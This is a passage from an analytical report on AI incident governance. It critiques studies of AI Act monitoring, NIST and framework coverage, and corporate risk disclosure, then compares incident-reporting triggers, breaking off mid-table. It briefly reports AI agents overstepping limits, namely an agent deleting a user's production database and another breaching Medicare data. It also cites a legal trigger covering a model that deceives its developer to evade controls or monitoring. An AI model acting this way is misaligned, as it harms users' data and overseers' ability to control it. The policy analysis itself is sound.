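Who detects a harm first is also a poor test of whether a provider complies with Article 72. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Act defines post-market monitoring as providers' work to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they can identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The European Commission's *Article 72* allows the data to come from deployers or other sources. A provider may therefore be doing what the Article requires when it corrects a fault it learned of from a customer's complaint,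 even though someone outside the company detected the fault.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review of past agent runs, almost two months after the event. A coder could record that as internal detection, but it is weak evidence of effective monitoring.

### Duties that did not yet apply

The study describes the 77.1% as "non-compliance" with Article 72, but nobody could have breached that article in any of the 480 incidents because it did not yet apply. The study appeared in May, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the Act's general date of application as 2 August 2026. Article 73, on serious incidents, did not yet apply either.

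Under the original timetable, these duties were also due to start in August 2026, so the later delay to the high-risk rules does not explain the error. Because of the delay, few systems will count as high-risk until December 2027, which affects any attempt to repeat the study before then.

A researcher can still ask what the Act would have required if it had been in force, as long as they label the result as hypothetical. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and Mumtaz and colleagues applied it to the whole sample. Their 24 internal and 456 external cases add up to all 480 incidents, so they did not filter out systems outside the high-risk tier. They did restrict the GDPR results to 219 incidents.

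This could change the result considerably. Of the five systems mapped by hand, only the facial recognition software in the Williams case was high-risk. Article 72 would not have required monitoring of the other four even if the Act had been in force, so a lack of monitoring in such cases shows a scope gap.

In some cases, Mumtaz and colleagues also look for monitoring in the wrong organisation. They ask whether accountability began "inside the deploying organisation", but Article 72 places the monitoring duty on the provider. Reporters covering the Williams arrest, for example, concentrated on the police, who deployed the system, and had little reason to describe the supplier's monitoring.

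Even a diligent supplier might not receive the facts of such a case, because the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces that use the system.

### What silence in the reports can show

*From Incidents to Insights* notes that AIID relies mainly on journalism, which limits what researchers can learn from it. A provider's monitoring plan is part of its technical documentation, and reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, so a newspaper could cover an incident thoroughly without mentioning either.

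Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this problem. They describe their sample as publicly visible failures, not a full count of harms, and say that missing documentation may reflect either a real failure or limited reporting. They argue that both weaken public accountability because outsiders cannot confirm that anyone carried out the duty. This is a fair argument for more disclosure, but not for treating unreported actions as if they never happened.

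The study also treats silence differently from one framework to another. If the reports contain no evidence of monitoring, the incident usually counts as non-compliant with the AI Act. If they contain no evidence of data protection measures, it usually counts as undetermined under the GDPR. The results depend heavily on that choice:

| GDPR rating | Incidents | Share of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 3.7% |
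| Non-compliant | 9 | 4.1% |
| Insufficient evidence | 202 | 92.2% |

If missing information counted as non-compliance for the GDPR, as it does for Article 72, the GDPR's failure rate would rise from 4.1% to 96.3%, well above Article 72's 77.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of monitoring under the Act and a lack of evidence under the GDPR. Treating missing information differently could produce that contrast even if the reports were equally uninformative about compliance with both laws.

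The study also reports that organisations had no response plan in place before 92.7% of incidents, no accountability structure before 91.5% and no communication protocol before 90.6%. These figures have the same weakness, because they too come only from searches of public reports.

The response figure is especially doubtful. The search terms for "Manage 2" concern remedies and corrections after an incident, but the study presents the result as the share of incidents with no plan in place beforehand. If 92.7% lacked a response, only 35 incidents had one. Yet the study found that organisations had recalled, suspended or withdrawn the system in 276 incidents, which should surely count as responses.

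### The NIST labels

Most of the study's descriptions of the NIST categories do not match NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*:

| Study's label | What NIST's category covers | Where NIST places the study's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Manage 1: ongoing monitoring | Setting priorities among assessed risks and responding to them | Manage 4.1, Measure 2.4 |
| Manage 2: risk response | Strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm, including response and recovery | Manage 2.3 and parts of Manage 1 and 4 |
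| Manage 3: communication and transparency | Risks and benefits from third parties | Manage 4.3 |
| Manage 4: decommissioning | Plans for treating risks, recovery and communication, and monitoring of those plans | Manage 2.4, Govern 1.7 |
| Govern 4: accountability | An organisational culture that considers and communicates risk | Govern 2 |

Only the label for Manage 2 is broadly right. The label for Manage 4 partly fits, because subcategory 4.1 includes decommissioning in what a monitoring plan should cover. The labels for Manage 1, Manage 3 and Govern 4 name subjects that NIST deals with elsewhere.

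The wrong labels do not affect how often the software found its keywords, so readers can still use the 57.5% figure for withdrawals by attaching it to Manage 2.4, which covers mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. But the study's low result for "Manage 3" does not show that organisations neglect their suppliers, because the software never looked for evidence about third parties. Anyone who revised NIST's text based on the study's labels would revise the wrong passages.

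The study's overall NIST score has a further problem. The study rates 48.8% of incidents as highly aligned with the framework, mostly because so many systems were withdrawn. Manage 2.4 concerns the mechanisms an organisation has in place and the responsibilities it has assigned. A company that hurriedly switches off a product after bad publicity may have had neither, but the withdrawal would still raise its score.

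The study also contains smaller errors. It expands GMF, an abbreviation used in AIID, as "Global Monitoring Framework", but Paeth and colleagues explain that it stands for Goals, Methods, and Failures, a set of labels. The study's summary of serious incidents omits the disruption of critical infrastructure, one of the four kinds of harm that Mishcon de Reya lists. If the severity flag followed that summary, the Article 73 results would leave out such cases.

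### Whether the failures are "systemic"

Mumtaz and colleagues call the governance failures systemic, writing that "the same incidents tend to escape multiple frameworks simultaneously" and citing the 47 incidents (9.8%) that were non-compliant under two or more frameworks. Such overlap is uncommon in their data. About 370 incidents failed Article 72, and at most 47 of those also failed another framework.

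They also report the overlap between each pair of frameworks as a Jaccard index, which is the number of incidents that fail both frameworks divided by the number that fail at least one. The overlap ranges from 2.2% to 11.3%, which they describe as consistently low.

A low overlap does not rule out a common cause, because the overlap depends on how many incidents are non-compliant under each framework. Only nine incidents were non-compliant under the GDPR, so even if all nine had also been non-compliant with Article 72, the overlap would be only about 2.4%.

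A better test would compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Since about 77% of incidents failed Article 72, 50 incidents chosen at random would include about 39 that did. If 50 incidents failed the NIST framework and 39 of them also failed Article 72, that would be no evidence of a connection, but 48 shared failures would be. Mumtaz and colleagues do not report this comparison.

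If many of the 202 undetermined GDPR cases did involve a breach, the true share of incidents that failed several frameworks could be much higher than 9.8%. The data therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that the failures are systemic.

The study's first policy recommendation has similarly weak support. Mumtaz and colleagues argue that binding duties backed by penalties appear to work better than voluntary ones, at least where the duties are specific. But the voluntary NIST framework scored higher in their study, with high or moderate alignment in 60% of incidents, while 9.4% met or partly met Article 72 and 3.7% of the applicable cases complied with the GDPR. These scores measure different things, so they can't show whether binding or voluntary frameworks work better.

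### Findings that hold up

The GDPR result is the most reliable because the study correctly labels it an evidence gap. The regulation already applied throughout the period, but in 92.2% of the relevant incidents the public record was not enough to determine whether the organisation had complied.

The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents is credible as a description of AIID, but it does not measure how often companies find their own faults, since incidents they fix privately rarely reach the database. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) gives some support to the narrower reading. It examined 202 AI privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users reported too few of them. However, it looked at who disclosed an incident, which can differ from who detected it because a company may know about a fault for months before a journalist reveals it.

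The high rate of withdrawals is perhaps the most useful result for further study. Recalls and shutdowns are public events that journalists tend to report, so a search of news articles should find them more reliably than it finds internal monitoring plans. Mumtaz and colleagues say that these withdrawals typically came after harm and under outside pressure, but they do not say in how many cases.

The 57.5% figure still needs a manual check. If one in five of the withdrawals were false matches, the rate would fall to 46%, not counting any withdrawals the search missed. A reviewer could also record fixes to products that stayed on sale. For example, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, but a search for recalls and shutdowns would probably not count that fix.

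## Risks that framework texts and company filings leave out

Researchers who start from news reports cannot find gaps that no journalist has covered, but they can also look for gaps in documents. They can search the frameworks for known causes of failure, count how many laws and policies mention each risk, or compare incidents with the warnings that companies gave their investors. Studies from 2026 used all three methods, and their lists of omissions only partly overlap.

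### Ten causes of failure in government

By the time the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools, many were already using such tools to draft policies and letters. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) treats this case as typical. It identifies ten ways AI can undermine cybersecurity in public bodies and checks whether five frameworks address them.

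Two of the five, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, concern AI. The others are NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT, a framework for managing IT from the professional association ISACA. Each framework received one of three ratings for each cause:

- **Full:** it has explicit controls or accountability structures for the cause.
- **Partial:** it has general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially.
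- **None:** it has no relevant provision.

| Cause of failure | CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001 | COBIT | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt AI faster than rules can change | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| No unit is responsible for how staff use AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Procurement rules ignore AI-specific risks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
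| Security teams are too small for the new threats | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Alert fatigue | None | None | None | None | None |
| Breaches at AI suppliers | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staff use unapproved AI tools | None | None | None | None | None |
| Citizens' data goes to foreign platforms | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| AI decisions that nobody can explain | None | None | None | Full | Full |
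| Staff know too little about AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Only six of the fifty ratings are "Full" and 21 are "None". Two causes have "None" in every column.

One omitted risk is the use of unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI. An official might paste a citizen's file into a consumer chatbot to get a summary. The file sits on a company's servers, possibly abroad, and the official's employer has no log of the transfer. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. They give no separate figure for civil servants.

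The other risk is alert fatigue. AI tools that look for intrusions raise many false alarms, and analysts who spend their day dismissing them can miss a real attack. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 66% of security teams could not keep up with their alerts.

Salahuddin and colleagues took all ten causes from published research, surveys and official guidance. They did not code any incidents, so the matrix cannot show how often a cause has led to harm. They describe the ratings as analytical judgements and report no measure of agreement between raters.

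The "None" ratings for shadow AI look too strict under the study's own definitions. CSF 2.0 calls for monitoring staff activity and technology use (DE.CM-03), the AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), and ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on the acceptable use of information (A.5.10). None mentions consumer chatbots, but each is general guidance that a ministry could adapt, which is how the study defines "Partial". The ratings for alert fatigue are easier to defend, because CSF 2.0 calls for triaging incident reports but has no provision on how many alerts an analyst can handle.

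Several of the study's citations are also wrong:

- It credits the AI RMF's "Explain function" with full coverage of explainability. The framework has no such function, as the study's own list of its four functions confirms. The nearest provision is Measure 2.9, on explaining and documenting a model.
- It cites GV.OC-04 as the part of the AI RMF that deals with keeping pace with AI. That code belongs to CSF 2.0, where it concerns services that outsiders depend on.
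- It cites SC.AS-01 and SC.AS-02 for supply chains in CSF 2.0. Neither code exists, and the real supply chain category is GV.SC.
- It cites ISO/IEC 27001's control A.5.31 for data protection. That control covers legal and contractual requirements in general, and privacy comes under A.5.34.

Most of the affected ratings could still be justified with the right citation. For example, CSF 2.0 covers supply chains in detail. But the errors cast doubt on the statement that the ratings were "verified against the text of each framework document", so anyone who wants to reuse the matrix should check each cell first.

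The study's conclusion also goes further than its table. Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that no framework addresses shadow AI, the speed of adoption or the lack of a responsible unit in the detail the public sector needs, but their table rates all five frameworks "Partial" on the responsible unit and the AI RMF "Partial" on speed. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses products with AI in them, yet they place a ministry whose staff use consumer AI outside its scope.

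Even a correct "None" would not prove that no rule applies, because the matrix includes no legislation. For example, if the official's chatbot query contains personal data, the GDPR already makes the ministry responsible for keeping that data secure.

### What governance documents mention

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined far more texts in less detail. They used AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI. They had a language model assess how well each document covered each of 24 risks in a taxonomy developed at MIT.

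The pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) covered more than 950 documents. According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The collection had passed 1,000 documents by the April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026).

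AI welfare and rights appeared in the fewest documents, followed by multi-agent risks (harm that arises when several AI agents interact), the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Security weaknesses, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency were among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents come from the United States and that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. Because this bias inflates scores, the low scores are more believable than the high ones, and the risks with low scores have probably received little attention.

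"Governance failure" ranks near the top, but its score is especially doubtful. A law can set up an oversight board without identifying failed oversight as a risk, and an older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, states that the model did not interpret the category well enough for that ranking to be used.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same classifications for a closer study of 684 US federal documents. The sample covers January 2020 to 20 January 2026, and it includes bills that never became law. They measured two things:

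- **Breadth** is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk.
- **Depth** is the share of those mentioning documents that describe explicit measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | With explicit measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
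| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

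The risks that documents mention most often are not always the ones they address with explicit measures. Almost half of the documents mention security weaknesses, but fewer than a quarter of those describe explicit measures against them. Few documents mention toxic content, but those that do are more likely to include explicit measures than documents mentioning any other risk. For the rarest risks, the share with explicit measures is unreliable because so few documents mention them. One more bill with explicit measures against multi-agent risks would raise that share from 11% to 20%.

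Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid questions of who gains and loses from AI because the parties rarely agree on them, and leave out multi-agent risks because these are too new and technical. Their sample also predates much of 2026's experience with AI agents.

#### When general law fills the gap

AGORA leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and Hung and colleagues repeatedly warn that such laws may cover what looks like a gap. For example, a data centre that runs gas turbines needs an air pollution permit whatever its computers are used for. The count of 38 documents excludes these permit rules, so it understates how much US law limits the environmental effects of AI. Researchers need to check general law before they call a missing risk a scope gap.

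The same problem affects the study's comparison of economic sectors. Hung and colleagues set the documents beside a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk from 1 to 5. For each pair of a risk and a sector they calculated:

attention gap = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

A sector with a rating of 5 that appears in 20% of the documents on a risk has a gap of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The gap would close only if every document on that risk mentioned the sector, which will almost never happen, so Hung and colleagues use the scores to rank sectors rather than to measure how much regulation is missing. They calculate each sector's score by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a sector that receives more attention than its vulnerability suggests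 can also get a higher score.

Finance and insurance had the widest gap. Its median rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but it appeared in fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven broad groups of risks. Health care joined finance at the top when the score also counted depth. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that both sectors are already among the most heavily regulated in general, but argue that the result still deserves attention because general rules may not deal with problems such as opaque AI decisions.

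One of their examples is that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, but because of a labelling error, that figure may be about cyberattacks instead. Their appendix gives "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" a description of cyberweapons and gives "cyberattacks" a description of fraud. The numbers of the two categories are also swapped relative to MIT's taxonomy.

A smaller comparison by one person suggests that the neglect of economic and social risks extends beyond US federal documents. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and Anthropic's safety policy, on 29 risks. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The scoring is deliberately strict, with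 at most 1 point for an aspiration in a preamble, so low averages were likely.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings and may be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. The SEC has declined to write separate disclosure rules for AI, so companies use this general test to decide which AI risks to disclose.

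The test reflects **financial materiality**, the view that companies need to disclose only what matters to investors. Its defenders expect companies to disclose harm to other people eventually, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under **impact materiality**, a company should disclose the harm it may do to others, even if that harm never costs it anything. The EU's sustainability reporting standards require both, an approach called **double materiality**, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

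Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether harm to others does reach the filings. They collected 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Then they matched the two sets as follows:

1. A language model assigned each incident to one of MIT's 24 risks, the same list that Hung and colleagues used.
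2. The model read every passage about AI in the companies' risk sections and recorded which of the 24 risks it named.
3. For each incident, the researchers looked at the latest annual report at the time, together with any quarterly reports since, to see whether the company had already named that risk.
4. They repeated the check for the company's next periodic filing, and also looked for any separate announcement about the incident.

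The two checks give four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Named before? | Named after? | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, its owner, had warned of "harmful content". |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image by itself. Snap's next report warned that its AI might not work as intended. |
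| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems collected data on minors. Its next report no longer had a passage naming AI privacy risks. |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse pierced a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. |

The four outcomes cover 1,901 of the original 9,001 incidents. Most of the rest were excluded because they involved no company registered with the SEC. This excluded OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet and was the developer in two of the five incidents mapped by hand. It also excluded most cases of deliberate misuse, which make up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those matched. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

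#### Which harms the filings miss

The results differ sharply by kind of harm. "System failures" here are false output, unreliable systems and attacks on AI systems. "Social system harms" are mass disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and centralisation of power. In one such incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. "Representational harms" are discriminatory or toxic outputs that affect whole groups of people.

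| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed overall | Missed in the early years | Missed since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Representational harms | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

The 50% figure is an average over more than ten years. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026, so the later figure better describes current filings. Coverage of social system harms has hardly improved, though.

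A company that names more risks will match more incidents by chance. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk labels among each company's incidents within the same year, repeating this 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had named the risk in advance for an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance can explain much of the coverage of system failures, but not the near absence of coverage for social system harms.

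The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had named the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms. Across the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, the gap was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 in the whole sample. Dating incidents by when a database recorded them, rather than when the harm began, lowered the overall share of missed incidents only to 47%.

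How finely the researchers divide the risks matters much more:

| How close a match must be | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad group out of seven | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven broad groups, the share of missed social system harms falls from 98% to 58%. Allmendinger and colleagues object that broad groups create false matches, because a warning about wrong chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. That is a good reason to prefer the finer list, but the 98% figure then depends on companies naming a quite specific risk.

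Alphabet's annual report from January 2024 shows how much this choice can matter. In it, Alphabet warned that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". The coders found several risks in the same passage, including discrimination and effects on employment, but no social system harm, so the Turkish news incident counts as missed. Another reader might see a warning about such harm, but one too vague to be of much use to an investor or a publisher.

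The checks on the coding mostly concern false matches. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, two language models each judged that the matched passage described the harm in 89 cases, although almost half of those passages were general statements about the company's AI. There was no equivalent check of the missed incidents. A human coder labeled 100 random passages and agreed closely with the model (kappa 0.89), but no more than 2% of the companies ever named any one of the social system harms, so the sample probably contained few or no warnings about these harms.

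#### Does disclosure follow the money?

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can penalize them for it. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or stop using the service. If a search engine weakens a country's independent press, the harm falls on the public, and usually no individual has a claim. In almost two-thirds of the warnings about unreliable or otherwise unsafe systems (245 of 383), the company named only itself as the party that would suffer.

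Some of the evidence fits this argument less well. Fraud should be costly to the companies whose products criminals use, yet companies missed 42% of fraud incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to US law, which largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon had named the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. They suggest that one incident is too small to matter to such large companies. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no cost data to test them.

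Companies seem to have adopted the same warnings at about the same time, whether or not they had recently had a similar incident. Of the 972 occasions on which a company named a risk for the first time, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after a similar incident at that company. The companies may all have foreseen the same lawsuits, or their lawyers may have copied wording that was becoming standard.

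Incidents rarely change a warning that is already in place. Of the 1,901 incidents, only 23 led a company to add details of the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported only 33. An incident may therefore count as "covered" even though it does not appear in the filings.

Allmendinger and colleagues stress that an incident missing from a company's filings does not show that the company broke the law. If the harm did not cost the company enough to matter to investors, the disclosure rule did not apply, which is a scope gap. If it did and the company failed to disclose it, there may be a performance gap. The public record does not show which case applies, so a careful coder would record an evidence gap for most of the 950.

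Allmendinger and colleagues give two reasons why filings written for investors should list harms to the public. The first is that few other public records exist, since reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act go to the authorities. The second is that publicity can change behaviour, and they cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Their own examples of AI companies that fixed a problem do not support the second reason. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 driverless cars and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition, but both acted under pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

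### Which omissions recur

No omission appears in all the studies, partly because they looked for different things. Salahuddin and colleagues list causes of failure inside an organisation, while the MIT taxonomy lists harms and dangers. If an official leaks a citizen's file through an unapproved chatbot (an example of "shadow AI"), the taxonomy classifies the leak as a loss of privacy, just as it would a leak from an approved system. The federal and company studies therefore could not have found that shadow AI was missing.

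| Possible omission | Five frameworks | 684 federal documents | Company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of unapproved AI tools | None in all five | No such category | No such category |
| Alert fatigue | None in all five | No such category | No such category |
| Centralisation of power | Not examined | 21 mention it, 1 with explicit measures | 95% of incidents missed |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | Not examined | 41 mention it, 12 with explicit measures | 100% missed |
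| Disinformation and surveillance | Not examined | 130 mention it, 50 with explicit measures | 97% missed |
| Devaluation of human effort | Not examined | 16 mention it, none with explicit measures | 30–42% missed |
| Multi-agent risks | Not examined | 9 mention them, 1 with explicit measures | No separate figure |
| Environmental harm | Not examined | 38 mention it, 2 with explicit measures | No separate figure |

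The centralisation of power is the clearest recurring omission, because federal documents and company filings both leave it out almost entirely. Damage to the information ecosystem is the next clearest. Only 6% of the federal documents mention it, though nearly a third of those describe explicit measures. Harm to jobs is a less clear omission. It appears in 5% of the federal documents, and companies missed more than half of such incidents overall, but their record on this and similar risks has improved considerably since 2024.

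Disinformation and surveillance are missing only from the company filings. Almost one in five federal documents mentions them, which suggests that legislators consider them a danger to the public but companies don't expect them to harm their own business.

The devaluation of human effort shows the opposite pattern. Federal documents on AI hardly mention it, but it is among the risks that companies disclose most often. The coding helps explain this difference, because coders counted Alphabet's warning to investors about "intellectual property infringement" as the devaluation of human effort. Writers and artists can sue over infringement under copyright law, which is much older than AI and therefore absent from AGORA. This is the kind of apparent gap that Hung and colleagues warned about. But copyright law covers only part of the risk. It gives no claim to an illustrator who loses work because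 clients now prefer cheap generated images that copy nobody.

Multi-agent risks and environmental harm stand out only in the governance documents, because Allmendinger and colleagues do not report separate results for them. Shadow AI and alert fatigue appear only in the five-framework matrix, which has the weakest evidence.

The federal and company studies agree, but they are not fully independent because both used Claude models to apply MIT's taxonomy. If a category is vague or the models tend to overlook it, both studies would report it as omitted.

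The three papers also give similar explanations. Salahuddin and colleagues blame a structure in which no unit of a public body is responsible for how staff use AI. Hung and colleagues suspect that coverage is thin where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where it is unclear who should act. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that the deciding factor is whether anyone can hold the company to account. Only the data from company filings come close to testing this idea. Companies missed 55–64% of discrimination and privacy incidents, where a victim can often bring a claim, and 95–100% of social system harms, where usually nobody can.

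## Which incidents the reporting rules would catch

News reports and investor filings leave out many incidents, so lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to report some of them to the authorities. These rules would miss most of the five incidents mapped by hand. None of the five would clearly trigger a report under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, or under the laws of California and New York. The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents, and that requirement probably covers two of the five.

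### The triggers side by side

Two articles of the EU AI Act require providers to report a "serious incident". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both use the Act's four kinds of harm: harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment.

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which developers train with the largest amounts of computing power. Its term is "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that qualify:

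- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

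California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York legislators replaced the RAISE Act's original threshold with California's definition. The New York law takes effect at the start of 2027, as does a similar one in Illinois. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has yet clearly met the SB 53 definition.

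| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | No | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No, but the code has companies use them internally | No duty to publish |
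| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception that increases catastrophic risk | No, but the state publishes a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | As in California | No duty to publish |
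| OECD definition | Nobody | Nobody | None | No; the OECD calls them hazards | The OECD's own monitor is public |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The code of practice allows two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

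The EU's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and California's from its discovery. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, so a five-day limit would have expired by 17 August and a fifteen-day limit by 27 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, but none of these rules would have required that email, because they require reports to regulators, not to the organisation that suffered the intrusion.

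Article 73 also has exceptions that limit what a regulator can learn from the reports. If another EU law already requires equivalent reporting for an Annex III system, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The same exception applies to medical devices. When a surgical robot injures a patient, for example, the report goes through the medical device system, so anyone who studied only Article 73 reports would miss it.

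After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This could close some evidence gaps, at least for regulators, because the provider could not quietly overwrite its logs while fixing the fault.

### How the Commission treats indirect causes

The AI Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an error as an indirect cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only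 those who remain.

The draft applies this test only when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected errors but gives no example of such an error. A provider might call a doctor's failure to check the scan unexpected, even though designers of medical software know that busy doctors tend to trust the software.

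A second limit is that, under the draft, breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", a threshold that the Act itself does not set. (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) The draft illustrates indirect causation with an applicant who loses a loan because of a wrong credit score. That case alone would probably not require a report, but a scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods would. The provider therefore has to notice the pattern before the duty arises, and a provider that monitors poorly may never notice it.

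The European Commission released the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act had required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version, and several lists in the draft still end in placeholders. Coders should therefore record one result under the Act's wording and another under the draft.

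### The five incidents against each trigger

Like the mapping by hand, the table is based on the assumption that every rule applied in full, in every country and on every date. California and New York share a column because they use the same definition.

| Incident | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) | SB 53 and RAISE | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams arrest | Disputed | No: not a general-purpose model | No: not a frontier model | Yes |
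| Raine v. OpenAI (allegations) | No: not high-risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
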